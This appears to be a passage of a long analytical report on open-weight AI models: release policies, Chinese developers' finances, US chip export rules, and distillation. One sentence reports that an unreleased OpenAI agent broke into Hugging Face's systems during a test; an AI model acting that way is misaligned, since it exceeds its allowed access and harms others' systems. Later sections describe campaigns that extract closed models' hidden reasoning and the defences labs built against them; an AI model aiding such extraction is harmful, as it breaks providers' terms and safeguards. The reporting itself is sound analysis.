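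Nvidia did not mention open models or their funding when it announced his return. Its own programme was still running on 1 December, when it announced Nemotron 4 Super, but it must have begun work on that model long before Huang resigned, and a cut in November would take months to show. The better signs will be whether Nvidia trains a successor to its largest Nemotron and whether it joins the next funding rounds of the start-ups it backs.

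Nvidia's money has not brought it close to the frontier so far, and its Nemotron 3 Ultra lags by 14 months. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis blames a shortage of talent. He says that most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that the rest are spread across start-ups. He thinks Moonshot's researchers are probably as good as those at the American labs. If he is right, Nvidia's support may do more to keep several open developers operating than to help any of them catch up with the leaders.

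### Do leaders close and challengers open?

The table compares the nine companies. The distances for Thinking Machines and Meta are lower limits. Lambert ranks Inkling 2 Small below Ergo and above the earlier American open models. A closed model reached Ergo's level on 9 June, so any model weaker than Ergo matches a closed one from that date or earlier.

| Company | Main income | Distance from the frontier | What it publishes |
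|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and access to models | At the frontier | A lesser model, gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Subscriptions and access to models | At the frontier | No Claude weights |
| Google | Advertising, with a large cloud business | At or near the frontier | A lesser family, Gemma |
| Meta | Advertising | At least four months (Muse Spark Open, October 2026) | Its flagship of August 2026, ten weeks late |
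| Amazon | Retail and cloud services | About six months (Ergo, December 2026) | Its best known model |
| Nvidia | Chips | About 14 months (Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026) | Its best models |
| Thinking Machines | Fine-tuning service and investors' money | At least five months (Inkling 2 Small, November 2026) | Inkling 2 Small |
| Mistral | Access to models and work for businesses | Further behind than Thinking Machines, on Lambert's ranking | Sometimes its best model |
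| Reflection | Investors' money | Behind Thinking Machines, on Lambert's ranking | Beam, from a company founded to build open models |

At the end of 2026, the three companies at the frontier keep their best models closed, and the six behind them publish their best or something close to it. If three of the nine companies closed their models at random, the chance that they would be the three at the frontier is 1 in 84. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the pattern agrees with Habibi's finding that developers publish less often when they are far ahead of the best open model. But the result depends on the date, because in April Meta was behind the frontier and kept its best model closed, and Amazon had not yet released Ergo.

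The companies are also less independent than the sum requires. Nvidia has a stake in three of the six challengers. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so both profit from a leading closed lab whatever they do with their own models. All nine companies were also reacting to the same Chinese releases, which had already reduced what a second-rate closed model could earn.

The prediction is that a company will close its models *as it catches up*. Only a company that has changed its release policy can provide a test of this, because a difference between leaders and challengers at one date doesn't show that any company changed.

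OpenAI and Mistral fit fairly well with the idea that companies stop releasing their best models when they get ahead. OpenAI stopped publishing its best models with GPT-3, when it was moving into the lead and starting to sell access. Mistral kept its flagship model closed when it thought it was second only to OpenAI, and released a later flagship openly after falling behind.

Amazon fits the same pattern, though it moved from closed to open. It kept Nova closed while it was trying to compete with the leading labs, and published Ergo after giving up the lab that was meant to compete with them. Amazon seems to release a model openly when it cannot sell the model at a premium but can use it to sell something else.

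Meta does not fit the prediction well. Llama 3.1 405B came closer to the best closed models of its day than any other Western open model in this record, and Meta published it at once. Meta turned towards closed models after Llama 4 had fallen behind, when the prediction would have it stay open. The prediction could still hold if Meta closed because it hoped to catch up and sell the result, then reopened when it had not caught up. That is probably right, but an explanation that covers both catching up and hoping to catch up is hard to prove wrong. A simpler difference between 2024 and 2026 is that Meta had nothing to sell in 2024. Once it had a paid interface, it began to delay its flagship and restrict the licence.

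Four companies are too few to establish a rule, especially when one of them needs a special explanation. No American or European company has yet released the weights of a frontier model that was already making a lot of money from paid access. Muse Spark Open comes closest, since Meta was selling access to the model before it released the weights, but the model was some months behind the best ones and Meta had other income.

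Meta's next large model, codenamed Watermelon, would be a better test. Zuckerberg said in September that it was much more advanced and due soon, but would not say whether it would reach the frontier. If it does, and customers pay for it, Meta will have the same reason as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep its model closed.

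## Whether Chinese developers can keep releasing strong models

The strongest open models come mainly from four Chinese companies. Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are start-ups that sell access to their models, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a shopping and cloud-computing group. Amazon and Meta now publish good models too, but in early December 2026 the best American open-weight model was still about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. Any forecast for open models therefore depends heavily on whether the four Chinese companies can afford to keep releasing them, and whether they will want to.

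### What a Chinese company gains by publishing

Many foreign businesses would hesitate to send their customers' data to a server in China, but if a Chinese model's weights are public, they can run it elsewhere. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, and it said that the Chinese models it uses are all open and "run only through approved US-based service providers", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Alibaba would have had a much harder time winning that business with a closed Qwen on its own servers.

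Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, which matters to customers outside the United States. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month after the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026).

Releases also help start-ups raise money. Lambert argues in Interconnects that Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to benchmark scores than American closed labs do, because they need to convince investors and users that they are keeping up with the frontier. Releasing a model for free download lets outsiders check that claim. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, saying that publishing was more a cultural choice than a commercial one and made the company attractive to talented people.

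American export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train new models, but they also give those developers another reason to release the weights. American cloud companies have plenty of the chips that Moonshot cannot legally import. Publishing Kimi's weights lets these companies host the model on those chips, and Moonshot's revenue-share licence is meant to make the largest of them pay for doing so.

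Alibaba is in a different position because it has its own cloud business and wants customers for it. A developer who starts with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's computers, but may just as easily rent Amazon's.

### Which models they hold back

Alibaba has long kept its largest models for its own cloud. It offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, both launched in 2025, only as paid services, and it has sold its Plus models the same way since 2024. Many of the smaller Qwen models were free to download. Alibaba made an exception in August 2026, when it released Qwen3.8-Max for download. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed in November looks more like a return to its usual policy than a new retreat from open releases.

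The other three still publish their flagships, though two of them now launch a model first and publish the weights later.

| Developer | Recent flagship | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Published under a revenue-share licence |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Withheld at launch |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Published about 11 days after launch, under a revenue-share licence |
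| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, late October 2026 | Published on 4 November |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Published after a delay for safety work |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Published under the MIT licence |

These delays of a week or two are much shorter than the ten weeks Meta took with Muse Spark 1.2, and too short to bring in many extra sales. A developer can also weaken a model before publishing it. In October Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). If so, the limits were slight, since Britain's AI Security Institute found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5.

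Alibaba, by far the richest of the four with annual revenue of well over $100 billion, is the one that closed its newest flagship. The start-ups kept theirs open. This fits the prediction if Alibaba thinks it can sell Qwen4-Max on its own cloud and the start-ups still need attention. It also means a rich developer is not necessarily a reliable source of open models.

### How long the money lasts

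The finances of Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up that publishes models, are the easiest to check because both had to disclose their accounts before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai lost $285 million in the first half of 2025, or about $48 million a month. Its share sale raised about $560 million, enough to cover losses at that rate for about a year. MiniMax was losing about $29 million a month and raised about $620 million, enough for 21 months. Both have probably increased their spending since, because their models have grown.

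Moonshot, which is still private, raised several times as much from investors in May as it was earning in a year. By July it was considering a listing too, according to a headline linked in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). DeepSeek does not publish accounts. Its owner's hedge fund paid for its early models, so it has depended less on outside investors.

The fall in Z.ai's share price around the launch of Kimi K3 also made it more expensive for the company to raise money by selling shares. A company whose shares have lost a third of their value must sell 50% more of them to raise the same amount.

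Even so, Lambert's forecast of funding trouble had not clearly come true by early December. The setbacks reported by then had causes other than a lack of investors. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* blames the US government and American rivals for clamping down on the rental of restricted chips and the distillation of American models, both of which Chinese companies had relied on to develop their own.

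That does not refute the forecast, because Lambert wrote "as soon as later this year", which sets no deadline. Even if funding stopped in December, his timing would put the effect on models between March and September 2027. By then it may be hard to tell whether he was right about the cause, because a chip shortage would slow the same companies over the same months, and investors are less likely to back a developer that can't get computers.

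### The rule on renting chips abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies legally got around much of this by renting the chips in data centres outside China, especially in South-East Asia. The New York Times, for instance, reported that an operator called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

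A new rule of 19 November 2026 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, targets this practice. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to a company that has its headquarters in China or whose ultimate parent does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later turns over to Chinese ones.

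"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or fewer if the chips are newer. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. That model is nearly two years old, and current flagship models are much larger.

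The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A Chinese developer could perhaps rent small, separate clusters for experiments, which use most of its computing, but it could not link them for a large final training run, so the rule seems likely to hurt that run most. Data-centre owners may also decide that Chinese customers are no longer worth the trouble. In November, some owners in Asia were already looking for American clients to replace them.

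Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change it. The rule's effect will also depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

The first reported effects are at Z.ai. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but later hoped to finish it by the end of the year, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. One person familiar with the work said the delay was partly due to American labs' better defences against distillation. The chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

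Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an older model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true beyond Z.ai's own tests, better design can partly make up for Chinese developers' shortage of chips, as it did for DeepSeek in 2024.

It is less clear how much Moonshot has relied on restricted chips. In July a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with its plans told Reuters that it expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing.

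### What slower releases would do to the lag

Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as the last one was. The average rises by half the time added to the interval.

Moonshot's six months apparently count only major versions, and it also publishes improved versions in between. Kimi K2.6 came out in April, K3 in late July and K3.1 Pro in early November, about 100 days apart. The table assumes a lag of 80 days at release, midway between the figures for K3 and K3.1 Pro. It also assumes that nobody else publishes a better model in the meantime.

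| Time between improved models | Lag on release day | Average lag | Lag just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days (the recent pace) | 80 days | 130 days | 180 days |
| 200 days (everything takes twice as long) | 80 days | 180 days | 280 days |
| A year (major versions only, with no updates) | 80 days | 263 days | 445 days |

The average in the first row is a little over four months, close to what Epoch AI measured in early 2026. It would rise to six months if every interval doubled and to almost nine if the updates stopped.

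But the table is too favorable to Moonshot in one respect, because it is based on the assumption that a model that takes twice as long will also be twice as big an improvement. That would be reasonable if Moonshot chose to wait and train something larger. But if it waits because it has half as many chips, the same training run takes longer. Suppose each new model still brings only the progress that closed labs make in 100 days but takes 200 days to arrive. Then the lag on release day rises from 80 days to 180 with the next model and 280 with the one after. Open models would fall behind by about another six months each year for as long as the shortage lasted.

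The truth is probably between these cases. Moonshot would keep learning from published research while it waited, and could use chips already in China or made by Chinese companies. It also still has some access to foreign data centres, so its estimate of a doubled interval is for a worse situation than it faced in November.

If every Chinese company stopped releasing open models, other developers would limit how far open models fell behind. If Amazon published a successor to Ergo every six months, and each was as far behind closed models as Ergo was at release, the lag would swing between roughly six months and a year. It would average near nine months, about twice the present average. No one knows whether Amazon will keep to such a schedule, since Ergo is its first release of this kind.

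### What Beijing wants

The Chinese state has encouraged open source for years. Its 2021 five-year plan supported open-source communities, and the cabinet's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 extended that support to AI. The 2025 plan also encouraged universities to count open-source work towards student credits and staff assessments. Successful companies get attention from China's leaders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on the day the company released R1, and President Xi Jinping a few weeks later.

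Some of the support is financial. In March 2025 alone, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all put money into Z.ai. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) calls open-weight releases a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, "backed by state policy and capital", and says that "the monetization phase has begun". Its foreword compares the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove.

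The comparison with Huawei fits how widely the models have spread better than it fits how much users depend on them. Huawei's customers had its hardware installed on their masts, while a company that runs Kimi on an American cloud can often switch to another model. The House committees also offer little to explain why Alibaba could close Qwen4-Max if Beijing directs releases. Baidu kept its models closed until DeepSeek's success led it to open them. Official policy seems to reward companies for publishing models without requiring them to.

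Which explanation of the motive is right may not matter much for the supply of open models. If the state is paying for market share, it has less reason to pay once foreign customers depend on Chinese models. If the companies publish to get noticed, they have less reason to do so as they become known. Either way, there would probably be more paid licences and more closed flagships, which Moonshot and Alibaba have started to produce. The government could also come to see China's best models as strategic assets and tell companies to keep them in the country, and the companies would have little choice.

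### Washington's year of not banning Chinese models

American officials spent much of 2026 discussing how to stop American companies from using Chinese models, but had not banned the practice by early December. In June, a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The Trump administration held off on adding them to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

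The launch of Kimi K3 in July made the argument more urgent. Many companies preferred Chinese models to better but more expensive American ones, and President Trump was under pressure to respond, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Officials considered government purchasing rules and cybersecurity warnings to discourage use of the models without banning them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

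Adding a lab to the Entity List would not have fully blocked Americans from using its models, though *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes a listing as effectively doing so. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans still use its models. In July, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, not their ability to download weights it has released publicly. A listing would probably hurt Moonshot mainly by reducing its revenue share.

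In August the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing powerful models before release. The plan exempted open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the voluntary tests would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but that open models might have to be tested too if they made a leap in capability. The exemption gave American companies a small extra reason to release their models' weights.

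Congress focused on government use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill of 1 October that would forbid federal agencies to use Chinese models or buy software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including all four discussed here. The ban would also cover models "substantially derived" from theirs, for example by fine-tuning or distillation. That could include American products. Meta reportedly used Qwen, among other models, to train Avocado, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that makes Avocado "substantially derived". Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

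In November the administration was considering a milder rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support. The House committees' report came two days later, and its first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out where Chinese models are already in use.

The chip rule hurt Chinese developers much more than any of this. It also formally repealed most of a January 2025 regulation that would have put export controls on the weights of some AI models. By the end of the year, the US government had added limits on the computers needed to make weights, while reducing limits on the movement of the weights themselves.

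### Would anyone replace the Chinese models?

Lambert thinks a ban on open models is impossible to enforce. Training a model near the frontier is cheap compared with running one for millions of people, so if the United States forbade open models above a certain size, some other country would eventually train one and publish it. Americans would then use it with less oversight than before. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) adds that a ban on Chinese models would only put American researchers at a disadvantage, because everyone else would keep using them. It would not reduce the danger from hackers, who could still download the models abroad.

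Restrictions could help some American suppliers. If American businesses had to give up Kimi and Qwen, many would want another open model, and Amazon, Meta and Nvidia would have more reason to provide one. In October, Nvidia was in talks to deepen its involvement with Reflection AI, in which it had already invested about $800 million. Lambert expected American open models to start winning back users in early 2027 even if there was no ban.

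Restrictions could shrink the supply of strong open models by cutting Chinese developers' revenue before equally good replacements exist. If American clouds could no longer host Kimi, Moonshot would lose perhaps its best way to pay for the next model, and would have less reason to release one openly. Zhou also expects narrow rules to have wide effects, because a company that sells to the Pentagon may drop Chinese models everywhere to be safe. A replacement would not be as good at first. The House report itself finds that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance, although the report came out eleven days before Ergo.

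Lambert's argument is convincing about a ban on using or publishing models, which would leave the world's ability to train them intact. It is less convincing about limits on chips. A country that wanted to take China's place would need thousands of advanced chips, and the November rule also requires licences to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. This makes it harder to start a new open developer in several of the places best able to host one. If the chip rule slows Moonshot and Z.ai as much as they fear, the best open models of 2027 may well come from Amazon or Meta and be further behind the frontier than Kimi is now. Their release would also depend on two companies that have kept their best models closed before.

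## How much open models depend on learning from closed ones

Chinese developers may run short of American models' outputs as well as chips. They have trained on these outputs, which American labs now guard much more closely. If open models need them to keep up, closed labs could widen the lag by stopping others from training on them, even without building better models.

### How one model teaches another

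Distillation once meant training a smaller "student" model to match all the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gave to possible outputs, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains. Closed labs don't show customers enough information to do this, so outsiders train on the text the teacher generates, which is what most people now mean by distillation.

Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at repairing software. It collects thousands of bugs and has the teacher model try to fix each one. It runs the repaired programs, discards the attempts that fail, and trains the student to predict the successful ones token by token. It then trains the student on new bugs with reinforcement learning.

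The reasoning that a teacher model writes out before its answer is often the most useful part to train on. These worked solutions have become much longer in public training sets. Stanford's Alpaca set, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of its models' reasoning, partly because the full text would be useful for training other models.

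A teacher model can also invent tasks, remove errors from training data or grade the student's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington security think tank. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest closed models as graders, because he thinks it would cost too much and wouldn't help much.

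### What carries over, and at what price

When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compared their scores, in per cent:

| Model | Weights used at a time | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (school competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
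| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Skill at familiar kinds of problems seems to transfer well, even to a small model, but broad knowledge transfers less well. OpenAI's distilled "mini" models are also often weak at recalling facts.

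Long tasks are also harder to teach this way. A student model that has only seen successful solutions has little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, but the student has to make the attempts itself, and generating them takes most of the computing. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts had great trouble switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

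Distillation is cheap because the student model's developer pays for the teacher's answers, not for the research behind them. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At the July 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.8, $25 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost $100,000. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $2.5 million at the same price. The company spent $142 million on computing for research and training in the first nine months of 2025. Filtering the tokens and training on them cost extra, but the saving is still large.

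Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. A company that cannot buy enough chips can pay as it goes for a closed model's answers, which the American lab's computers generate.

### A company's own models and its rivals'

Companies regularly distil their own models, as Meta did to make Muse Glimmer from Muse. Lambert thinks good distillation from Opus helps explain why a version of Claude Sonnet once outperformed that larger model. A distilled model can therefore surpass the one it learned from if its developer adds enough good training.

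Learning from a rival's model uses the same technique but often breaks a contract. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers from using their outputs to build competing models, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) accepts distillation that the developer authorises. The forum, an industry body, uses "adversarial distillation" for copying that it considers a safety and security risk.

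American companies also distill other developers' models. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2's Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi learned from Claude, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly, without Thinking Machines breaking Anthropic's terms.

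Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation is not theft of a model, because nobody copies the weights or the code. Sokhansanj says the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July there was no evidence that they had. Two months later, OpenAI reported a campaign designed to obtain that reasoning.

### Accusations and replies

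Anthropic made the most detailed early accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimates the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably in post-training, but thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

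The US government went much further in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named those three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the developers' strategy and said DeepSeek had used it for both V3 and R1.

On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so those requests came too late to help train K3, though they could have helped train K3.1 Pro. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per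 exchange, they would have yielded at most 400 million tokens, a twenty-fifth of the OpenThoughts 3 dataset. The yield may have been lower, because OpenAI counted all attempts rather than only successful ones.

The companies accusing others of distillation have money at stake. Artzi, who works for Google DeepMind, points out that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. In its November statement, OpenAI supported sanctions on foreign distillers and tighter export controls on chips, both of which would weaken its competitors. But Anthropic says it has turned away paying distillers who wanted trillions of tokens, which suggests it really believes copying hurts it, though not that it knows by how much.

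China's foreign ministry dismissed the American agencies' claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan (2026), *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A commerce ministry spokesperson also called them groundless, but added that distillation was common practice everywhere, including in the United States, and that Washington was applying a double standard (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The complaint about double standards is fair as far as the technique goes, but it doesn't address the charge that Chinese companies got around limits on access.

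### What the defences have achieved

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). It trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, restricted access to that reasoning and closed tens of thousands of accounts. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, and that some honest developers had to change their software (*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*).

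OpenAI tested its defences by using AI models as attackers. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, compares GPT-6 Astra at launch with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54% of the time against the older model and 0.2% of the time against the newer one. When the attacker sought the reasoning for the question in progress, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI also closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

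These figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic can only count the harvesting it detects. Even a large reduction in harvesting may leave enough data to be useful. A campaign the size of MiniMax's would still collect 10 billion tokens if it shrank by 90%, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1, and 1 billion if it shrank by 99%.

Another approach is to let people read the reasoning but make it less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) alters how a model chooses its words so that its answers stay mostly correct but student models learn less from them. In one example from a talk on the paper, the teacher model was right 80% of the time, while its students' accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. Some of the altered reasoning contained odd fragments of computer code, which a distiller might be able to filter out.

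### Measuring distillation's share

Both companies have tested what students gain from a teacher's full reasoning by training one student on it and another on summaries. The table gives the students' scores in per cent. OpenAI's students could reason for as long as the test permitted.

| Teacher | Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.8 | 80.4 |
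| OpenAI's Astra class, before reinforcement learning | ExploitBench (hacking) | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| OpenAI's Astra class, before reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro (security) | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Training on full reasoning clearly helped, but a light round of reinforcement learning helped more, raising the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro. The advantage of full reasoning depended on how many tokens the students could use for reasoning. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens on ExploitBench, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% after reinforcement learning, while the one trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%.

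We can't determine from these experiments how much open models depend on closed ones, because they only compare distilled students with each other. They measure the effect of hiding the reasoning, but not how good a student would be if it had never learned from Claude or GPT.

Indirect evidence doesn't settle the question either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on software tests than on abstract puzzles. This could equally be because software skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies put more effort into skills that sell. DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than MiniMax did, and Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek still builds some of China's strongest models. But that count leaves out exchanges with other models and any that Anthropic didn't detect.

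No one has adequately estimated how much of open models' capability comes from distillation. To do so, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model on the same budget. One copy would learn from a closed model, another from the best open model, and a third from human experts or its own successful attempts. Researchers would then put every copy through reinforcement learning and compare their scores on private tests. The gap between the first two copies matters most for the forecast, because developers who lose access to a closed model such as Claude can still train on the outputs of an open one such as Kimi.

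CNAS describes a simpler version of the experiment, which compares training with and without distilled data. It explains that outsiders can't run this at full scale because they lack the Chinese developers' base models and data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A clean comparison is difficult in any case because the internet is now full of AI-written text. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study the question. Smaller experiments could at least show how the effect of distillation changes with a model's size.

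### If the supply stopped

CNAS thinks the effect of distillation must be large. The accused companies are skilled and face fierce competition, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to distil on this scale for nothing. CNAS also cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and notes that China has few firms selling expert-written training data. But at a few million dollars for 100 billion tokens, distillation would be worth doing even for a modest improvement, which weakens the argument about strategy.

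Lambert accepts that distillation helps but wrote in Interconnects that it is "not a panacea" and that changes to it will not determine the balance between open and closed models. His main reason is that reinforcement learning now accounts for much more of a model's final performance. He also points out that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, though older versions of Claude could have been. Lambert also has an interest in the outcome, since he has worked on models that depend on distillation and opposes rules that might restrict it.

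In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) sees the teacher's answers mainly as a way to get reinforcement learning started. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. DeepSeek had already shown in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without a teacher's answers, although the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. A developer could instead let its model make many attempts and train it on the successful ones, or hire experts, as American labs do. Beren thinks Chinese labs prefer distillation because experts are slow and expensive.

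There is some evidence that developers can improve a model a lot by themselves. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Cognition trained Kimi K2.7 further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The model's score on Cognition's own programming test rose from 30.1% to 42.3%, close to GPT-5.5's 43.0%. It improved less on two public tests, by 8.8 and 4.3 points. Kimi had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so more of it still helped. But Kimi may have learned from closed models before Cognition began training it.

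Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap in computing power "several times", which allows a rough estimate of its effect in months. In the earlier example based on Aschenbrenner's figures, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power was a year behind. If distillation makes the follower's computing power three to five times as effective, the lag falls to between four and six months. That matches the lag Epoch AI measured in early 2026, though other explanations fit just as well. On this estimate, losing distillation entirely would add six to eight months to the lag.

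The true effect is probably smaller, because developers could still learn from open models, experts and any closed-model outputs that the defences failed to block. It would also mostly increase the lag once rather than every year, because a follower that loses a fixed advantage falls back and then improves at its old rate. Doubling the lag would still hurt companies that need to impress investors.

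The loss would be greater in some fields, and for some developers, than in others. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, citing a physics test on which American labs are far ahead. Law and accounting, where good training data is private, could be similar. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that hurts independent labs more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. That would be bad for open models, since Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are independent labs and publish most of the strongest ones. But losing access to distillation could help in the long run. Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, has suggested that relying on it may keep Chinese companies from learning the techniques they need to take the lead.

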